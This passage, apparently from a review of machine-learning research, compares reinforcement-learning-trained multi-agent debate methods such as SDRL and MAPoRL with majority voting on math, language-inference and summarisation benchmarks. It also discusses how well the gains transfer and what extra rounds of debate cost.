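Three SDRL agents that debated for one round wrote six answers and scored 54.4%, while five that only voted wrote five answers and scored 54.2%. With Qwen2.5-3B, three debating agents scored 35.1%, between votes of five (34.1%) and seven (35.3%). With about six answers, trained debate was therefore about as good as a vote by the same model. Its advantage over voting might be larger with ten answers, but testing that would require a vote of ten. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the vote of seven is a poor substitute because Liu and colleagues shortened the seven agents' responses to fit the context window, which cut some off.

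In a separate set of tests with larger votes, using 32 answers per question on the AMC and AIME problems and four on MATH 500, the 8-billion-parameter SDRL model averaged 65.0% with voting, compared with 61.6% after a five-agent debate. This doesn't show that voting is better for the same computation, because the vote used more than three times as many answers as the debate on three of the four benchmarks. On MATH 500, where the vote used fewer answers, the two methods were nearly equal, at 88.4% for the vote and 88.2% for debate.

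The two sets of tests may not be comparable, because they used different prompts and different programs to extract answers. In the solo tests, the SDRL model averaged 80.6% on AMC with one answer and 93.6% with a vote of 32. In the debate tests, its vote of five scored 80.0%. A vote of five should normally achieve much of the gain from a vote of 32, so something in the debate tests may have lowered the scores of the first answers. If some of those answers were incomplete or badly formatted, a second round would give the agents a chance to fix them, which would exaggerate the benefit of debate. But that can't explain the whole SDRL result, because the model trained alone had the same chance and its average still fell.

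### Transfer to other tasks and partners

Testing debaters on a task they did not train on makes it easier to separate collaboration from skill at the task. Park and colleagues used MAPoRL to train three agents on ANLI, a language-inference task, and tested them on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The trained agents' accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns, while untrained agents' accuracy fell to 64.0%.

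Training on language inference is unlikely to have taught the agents arithmetic, and Park and colleagues checked that it had not changed their accuracy when they answered alone. The final eight-point difference is therefore good evidence that the agents learned something general about revising answers. If both groups began at 67.7%, a little over half of the difference came from the trained agents improving on their first answers, and the rest came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that untrained agents had during debate. A vote over nine independent answers might also have raised accuracy above 67.7%, so the test doesn't show that debate was the best use of the computation.

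Collaboration also transferred in the other direction, from grade-school mathematics to language inference. Training together improved pairs of different base models too. This matters because the agents in the other MAPoRL experiments all share a base model and probably many of its weaknesses.

Supervised fine-tuning on good debates did not teach Park and colleagues' agents to collaborate in the same way. Training on transcripts of successful debates shows a model what to write but doesn't penalise it for giving way to a wrong peer. Imitation also did worse than reinforcement learning in Song and colleagues' quiz. The fine-tuned models in the ACC-Debate comparison did somewhat better, though most still did worse than the pair trained on better and worse responses.

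SDRL's benefits transferred less clearly from mathematics to other subjects. Liu and colleagues tested their models on commonsense questions, sentence completion, medical questions and HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. The model trained alone averaged 71.9% with a vote and 70.7% after debate. With SDRL, debate no longer lowered the average but barely raised it, from 73.6% with a vote to 73.8%.

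Much of this 3.1-point lead after debate comes from HH-RLHF, where SDRL scored 48.9% and the model trained alone scored 40.9%. Guessing between two replies should score about 50%, so neither model showed that it could do the task. Across the other three tasks, the lead was only about 1.4 points.

On news summaries, debate lowered both models' scores on ROUGE-1, which counts how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The SDRL model's score fell from 36.0 before debate to 34.7 after one round and 32.9 after two, and the other model's fell from 35.8 to 34.5 and 32.8. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, since a good revision may use different words. But summarising has no single right answer for the agents to recognise, so what they learned from mathematics may be of little use.

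SDRL agents kept most of their advantage with different partners. A team of three Qwen3-4B and two Qwen2.5-3B agents, all trained alone, went from 49.9% with a vote to 52.4% after debate. With SDRL versions of the same models, the team went from 50.4% to 55.4%. Three SDRL agents with two Qwen3-4B agents trained alone reached 56.9%, close to the 57.7% of five SDRL agents. SDRL also kept its lead when each agent saw only some of the others' answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, debate then raised SDRL's accuracy from 53.4% to 58.6%, and that of the model trained alone from 50.9% to 53.5%. SDRL's result was a point higher than when every agent saw all the answers. Showing each agent fewer answers also shortens the prompts, and here it did not reduce accuracy.

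### What further rounds cost

Additional rounds require more computation and don't always improve accuracy. *MADA-RL* reached 43.3% with a third round, which required nine messages per question instead of six. It was still less accurate than DeepScaleR after two rounds, and DeepScaleR wrote about a quarter fewer tokens even when both used two rounds. The low training cost of *MADA-RL* could matter more to a developer who expects the model to answer few questions. With heavy use, the cost of generating nearly 34,000 tokens per question would soon exceed any saving in training.

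Li and colleagues found that a third round of debate lowered the accuracy of their trained Llama-2 agents on GSM8K from 33% to 26%. They suggest that longer debates are harder to coordinate. SDRL agents also tended to lose accuracy in long debates, but they were more accurate than agents trained alone at every number of rounds tested.

Waiting time also grows with the number of rounds, because agents can't start a new round until their peers have finished the previous one. Zhang and colleagues found that generating a batch of training debates took 917 seconds with two rounds and 3,308 seconds with eight. Independent solvers can all write at the same time, so with enough hardware a large vote takes little longer than a small one.

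Developers can also use a debate-trained model without running debates. In solo tests, the 8-billion-parameter SDRL model averaged 56.3% with a single answer, compared with 52.7% for the model trained alone, and it needed extra computation only during training.
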